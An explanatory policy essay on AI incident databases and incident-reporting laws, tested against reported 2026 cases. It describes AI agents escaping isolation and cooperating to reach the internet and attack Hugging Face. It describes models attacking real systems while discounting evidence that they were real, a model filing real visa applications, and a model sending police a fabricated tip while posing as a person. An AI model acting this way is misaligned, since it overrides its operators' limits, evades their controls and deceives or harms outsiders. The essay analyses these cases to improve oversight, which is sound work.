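Chan and colleagues hope that counterparties could enforce agent identifiers as browsers enforce website certificates. Enforcement is easier for browsers, because they connect only to websites and can refuse any that lack a certificate. A website that refused every visitor without an agent credential would also turn away its human customers, so it first has to work out which visitors are agents. Some developers try to make that difficult. The Index cites one product marketed as able to browse "like a human".

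Some made-up numbers show the cost of guessing. Suppose a shop gets 100,000 visits, 5% of them from unlabelled agents. Its software detects 90% of these agents and mistakes 2% of the humans for agents:

5,000 × 0.90 = 4,500 agents refused

95,000 × 0.02 = 1,900 humans refused

Almost 30% of the visitors refused would be people, which few shops would tolerate. Instead of refusing suspicious visitors, a shop could limit them to a few requests a minute, as Chan and colleagues suggest. This would hardly bother a person but would slow down an agent trying to copy the whole site.

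Refusing agents that lack credentials is easier on interfaces that only software uses, such as the one in Warner's bill or those through which programs already send payments and place phone calls. There, the rule wouldn't block human visitors by mistake. A few large platforms or security companies could set the rule for many sites. They would also need to make registration cheap for people who run their own agents, perhaps with an automated service like the one Let's Encrypt offers websites.

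In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected operators to accept identifiers in return for an interface that was faster and more reliable than clicking through web pages. An agent that can't get into such an interface may still be able to use the ordinary website, so the offer becomes less attractive as agents get better at using pages designed for people.

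## AI incident databases and compulsory incident reports

The public learned from OpenAI that the agents that had broken into Hugging Face were its own. Volunteers and researchers have collected reports of AI failures for years, and lawmakers now require developers to report some kinds of failure. How much anyone can learn from the reports depends on which events they cover and who can read them.

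### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, is the best-known collection of AI incident reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run the AI Incident Tracker.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents Monitor | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
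| Where reports come from | Anyone can submit one, usually a news article | Software scans the news | The AI Incident Database |
| Who edits them | Human editors at a non-profit organisation | Mostly software, which groups articles about the same event | A language model, which sorts incidents by type of risk and severity |
| What counts | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves AI | Events that caused harm, and hazards that plausibly could | Whatever the AI Incident Database has accepted |
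| Size | More than 1,000 incidents by mid-2025 | Many thousands of incidents and hazards | More than 1,200 incidents in 2025 |

The MIT tracker adds analysis but no new incidents. If its charts show the same trend as the AI Incident Database, that doesn't confirm the trend, because both use the same reports.

The OECD also counts hazards and decides differently what counts as a single event, so its much larger total doesn't mean that it has found many times more accidents. If a gang uses a cloned voice to cheat fifty families, one editor might record a single incident and another fifty. Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some kinds of event are inherently ambiguous in this way. They also concluded that editors can't avoid some uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm.

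In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 4,743 reports on 962 incidents from the same database. They accept the criticism that news articles reveal little about why a system failed. Journalists seldom know what the developer tested or which safeguard broke, and an engineer usually needs that information. The articles are better evidence of how companies, victims and lawmakers respond after a failure, which is what the researchers used them to study.

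### Why the totals are not rates

Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. AI could have become more dangerous in that year, but people also used it far more. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between late 2023 and late 2024, from 100 million to 300 million. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

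Nobody knows any of the three for AI as a whole. With some invented numbers, suppose that in the first year people use AI a million times, one use in 10,000 causes an incident, and a fifth of the incidents reach the database. In the second year there are four million uses, the risk per use has halved, and two-fifths of the incidents reach the database:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.2 = 20

4,000,000 × 1/20,000 × 0.4 = 80

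The database's total would quadruple while AI became twice as safe to use.

News coverage also favours some kinds of incident. A chatbot's bizarre answer is easy to screenshot and share, but a person wrongly refused a loan by software may never learn that software was involved. Incidents inside AI companies are even harder for journalists to discover.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much two lists have missed by looking at their overlap. If one database had 1,000 incidents, another had 2,000, and 400 were in both, the estimated total would be:

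1,000 × 2,000 / 400 = 5,000

The overlap between two incident databases can be used to estimate the total number of incidents, provided the two lists are independent. If one database contains 40% of the incidents in the other, it may contain about 40% of all incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely on the press, so a famous failure is likely to be in both and an unreported one in neither. An estimate of the total based on their overlap would therefore be too low, possibly by a lot. The MIT tracker can't be used as the second list.

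### What developers must report

Some years ago, a British report urged the government to learn of novel AI harms "not through the news", according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. A legal duty to report could reveal incidents that journalists don't know about. The main reporting rules differ a good deal.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public access | Penalty |
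|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Confidential reports, with a yearly anonymous summary | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's AI office, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Confidential reports, with a yearly anonymous summary from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
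| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law, involving a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish | Mainly national law |
| US task force statement | "Incidents involving their models" | "Immediately" | The government and those affected | Companies should also tell the public | None named |

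The California deadlines and penalty come from *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a comparison of the two states' laws by the law firm A&O Shearman. AEI lists Illinois as a third state with incident-reporting rules.

New York requires every frontier developer to report incidents, including those too small to have to register, but the act's civil penalty applies only to large developers. A start-up with a very powerful model but little revenue would therefore break the law by not reporting an incident, but wouldn't face that penalty. The public can report incidents too. The state's office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

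Article 73 covers high-risk systems, so, like the EU's database, it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

Other countries are at earlier stages. *AI incident reporting*, an older regulatory review, describes a draft Chinese measure that would have brought harm from frontier models under general rules for cybersecurity incidents. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that Australia's government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal.

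### The federal "mandate"

On October 9, 2026, leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, announced that AI companies must report incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the full statement, which mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies but doesn't cite a law, define an incident or name a penalty.

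The memorandum is apparently the accord that Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, although Trump called it "morally binding". A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one, and companies that never signed the accord haven't made even a nonbinding promise. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), members discussed no new laws or rules at the task force's first official meeting, six days after the announcement. They assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build a reporting system.

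The government has other ways to pressure companies. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, which could include lying about an incident, but it would find it harder to punish a company that said nothing. For now, the federal requirement looks like a political demand, which large companies may well obey because they want the government's goodwill.

The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with much clearer definitions. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit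 limits, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Under the guidance, an agent's actions don't count as the main cause of a control incident if an attacker tricked it into misbehaving. This distinction helps engineers because a model that follows an attacker's instructions needs a different fix from one that oversteps its task on its own.

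### Testing New York's definition on the 2026 cases

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The act defines such a risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
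3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

New York's act takes effect in January 2027. California's law has used the same four-part definition since January 2026, and some good test cases arose that year.

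Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. The incidents caused no known deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so the first three parts do not apply. The fourth part requires deception of the developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. On those findings, Anthropic would not have had to report any of the incidents.

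That conclusion relies on the developer's own investigation. The developer decides whether a model deceived it and would also have to file the report, and nobody at the state office would know there was a decision to check.

OpenAI's case is harder to decide. According to Narayan, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were mostly copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with the usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and cooperated to reach the internet. This certainly defeated OpenAI's controls. It is less clear that the agents used "deceptive techniques", because they could have found a gap in a barrier without hiding it from the people watching. The exception for tests might not help OpenAI, because a test of hacking ability isn't designed to make agents deceive their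 developer. If investigators found in the logs that the agents had concealed their actions, there would be a good argument that OpenAI had to report the incident.

Two more cases became public in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that should have filled in a practice copy of a government form but sent applications through the real one. The State Department received 20 visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August, and processed none of them. In the other case, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages on July 18 when it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The model presented itself as someone who might know about the case (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI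 model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). This deceived the police but not Anthropic, so it falls outside the fourth part.

All of this applies only if the models count as frontier models. The act requires no incident reports about a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, whatever the model does. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has written that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold.

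There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition. A penalty of up to $3 million calls for a fairly clear trigger, and reports of trivial errors could overwhelm a small office. But the first three parts of the definition apply only after someone has been hurt or the damage is enormous. Only the fourth can give an early warning, and it does not cover a model that attacks strangers openly.

New York's office may still learn of such cases from the summaries of internal risks that large developers send it, but these don't have to describe particular incidents.

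### Which other rules would have applied

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act concerns high-risk systems such as recruitment tools, so it would not have covered the tests. Article 55 is more relevant because it requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and the attack on Hugging Face might qualify. However, the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Whether a test that reached the real world by accident would be exempt is open to dispute.

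NIST's definition of a control incident fits all these cases better, because it requires neither injury nor deception. Its examples include unauthorised communication with outsiders and exploiting a configuration mistake. It is still somewhat unclear what counts as "uninstructed", because testers had told Anthropic's models to attack something and had told Haiku to perform tasks on web pages. The reference to implicit limits probably settles this, since nobody meant the models to attack real companies or mislead the police. But the guidance is voluntary, and it came out after the incidents.

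Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a private agreement among leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is unclear how much the companies use it.

Some proposals would not have covered the tests either. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a compulsory system modelled on those in sectors such as nuclear power and aviation, but for incidents after deployment, and OpenAI hadn't released the model that did most of the damage in July. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes events that could have caused harm but did not.

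As far as anyone has disclosed, the public learned of these cases from the victims, the companies and the press, not from compulsory reports. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI identified its agents. Anthropic published its four cybersecurity cases itself. It also told the State Department about the visa applications, and the task force then gave its statement to journalists. Philadelphia's police announced the false tip, and Anthropic confirmed it in a report late that day.

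The October cases also show the limits of a reporting deadline. Anthropic discovered them in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8, at least eight days later, so a 72-hour rule would have sped up the report. But the Philadelphia tip had by then gone undetected for about ten weeks and the first visa application for at least four months. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or has good reason to believe it. The deadline does not shorten the time before that point, and a company that monitors its models badly may never reach it.

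### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

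The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details and return the part of the form that has the reporter's name on it. NASA publishes many of the anonymous reports in a searchable database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards. The programme has received around two million reports.

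Pilots who report a violation to NASA within ten days also get some protection from punishment. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided the violation was unintentional and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Aircraft operators must report accidents to a separate agency, which investigates them and publishes its findings.

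Aviation uses confidential reports for close calls and compulsory, mostly public procedures for accidents. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends a similar mix for AI, with an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents. It also suggests collecting some data automatically, which would reduce reliance on what companies choose to disclose.

Confidentiality is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly, so an anonymous report of a missed instruction could have come from almost any of them. Only a few companies run swarms of experimental agents, and a useful description of what went wrong might identify the company. A pilot who made a mistake wants to keep a licence, whereas an AI company has to consider lawsuits, lost customers and its share price. A confidential channel for individual engineers would be closer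 to NASA's system for aviation. California's SB 53 partly moves towards this by protecting certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

NASA's reports can't be used to calculate incident rates either, because they are voluntary. They have been useful mainly because pilots describe in detail how a mistake happened. The news articles in AI incident databases usually lack that detail.

### Crash reports and the Cruise case

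Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA originally gave companies one day to report serious crashes, and extended the deadline to five days in 2025. It publishes the data with some redactions.

The trigger is easier to apply than New York's because a company doesn't have to decide whether a crash shows an increased risk of catastrophe. It has to report a qualifying crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whoever was at fault. Crash totals can still mislead, because a company with more cars on the road will usually have more crashes. But some operators also publish how far their driverless cars have travelled, so researchers can calculate crashes per million miles. AI developers don't publish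 equally useful figures on how often their agents act.

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to a California regulator. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine:

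$1,500,000 + $112,500 + $500,000 = $2,112,500

The sum was small for a company of that size. California did far more damage when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. California could suspend the permits because Cruise needed them to operate. New York's AI office issues no permits, so it cannot make a comparable threat against a developer that files an incomplete report.

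The omission was discovered because there was a video. For an AI incident, the nearest equivalent is the developer's logs of what its agents did. NIST's guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs, an analysis of the cause, and a written review before the agents resume work. If companies followed this guidance, investigators could check a report against the logs, but they would first need the power to demand the logs.

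### Candour, publicity and New York's reports

A frank report may state what failed, when engineers noticed and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Lawyers who expect the report to end up in court will advise the company to write as little as possible.

New York exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law but grants no immunity. The office must consider passing the reports to the attorney general, who can sue large developers. An engineer's honest account of a broken safeguard could help prove that the company ignored its own safety framework.

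The federal government has moved towards leniency. In November, a month after its warning to developers, the task force recommended that agencies limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. According to Eastland, officials reasoned that existing standards may discourage companies from sharing important information. The idea resembles aviation's protection for pilots, but the public doesn't yet know whether it excludes deliberate or criminal conduct, as the aviation rule does. Federal agencies also can't promise anything on behalf of private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

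Keeping incident reports secret limits what others can learn from them. The public may not learn of an incident in New York in January 2027 until a year later, and then only as part of an anonymous total. If only two or three companies reported anything, the office might have to remove nearly all the detail to keep them anonymous. People harmed by a model and customers choosing between models might never learn about the incident.

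Judging by the crash reports, regulators could separate the facts from the analysis. A company could promptly publish what its model did, who was affected and whether the behavior had stopped, then explain the causes to officials in confidence. The published facts would usually reveal little to a competitor, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already published much more about their own incidents. Hoefer cites researchers at GovAI, a think tank, who recommend extending reporting rules to near-misses and encouraging early, candid reports. Confidentiality seems most valuable for near-misses, because outsiders seldom hear of one unless the company tells them.

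Under Narayan's plan, state officials would exchange confidential reports over a financial licensing platform, which could help them notice that an incident in their state resembles one in New York. The plan needs no new law, because the act already lets the office share reports with other government bodies. But the act exempts the reports only from New York's records law. Another state that received a copy might have to release it under its own law, so the states would need to agree on confidentiality first.

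Sharing among regulators also wouldn't reach the engineers at other AI companies who could fix the same fault in their own systems. NASA's alerts pass such warnings to airlines. NIST is still working on how to do the same for AI, and its notice *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.
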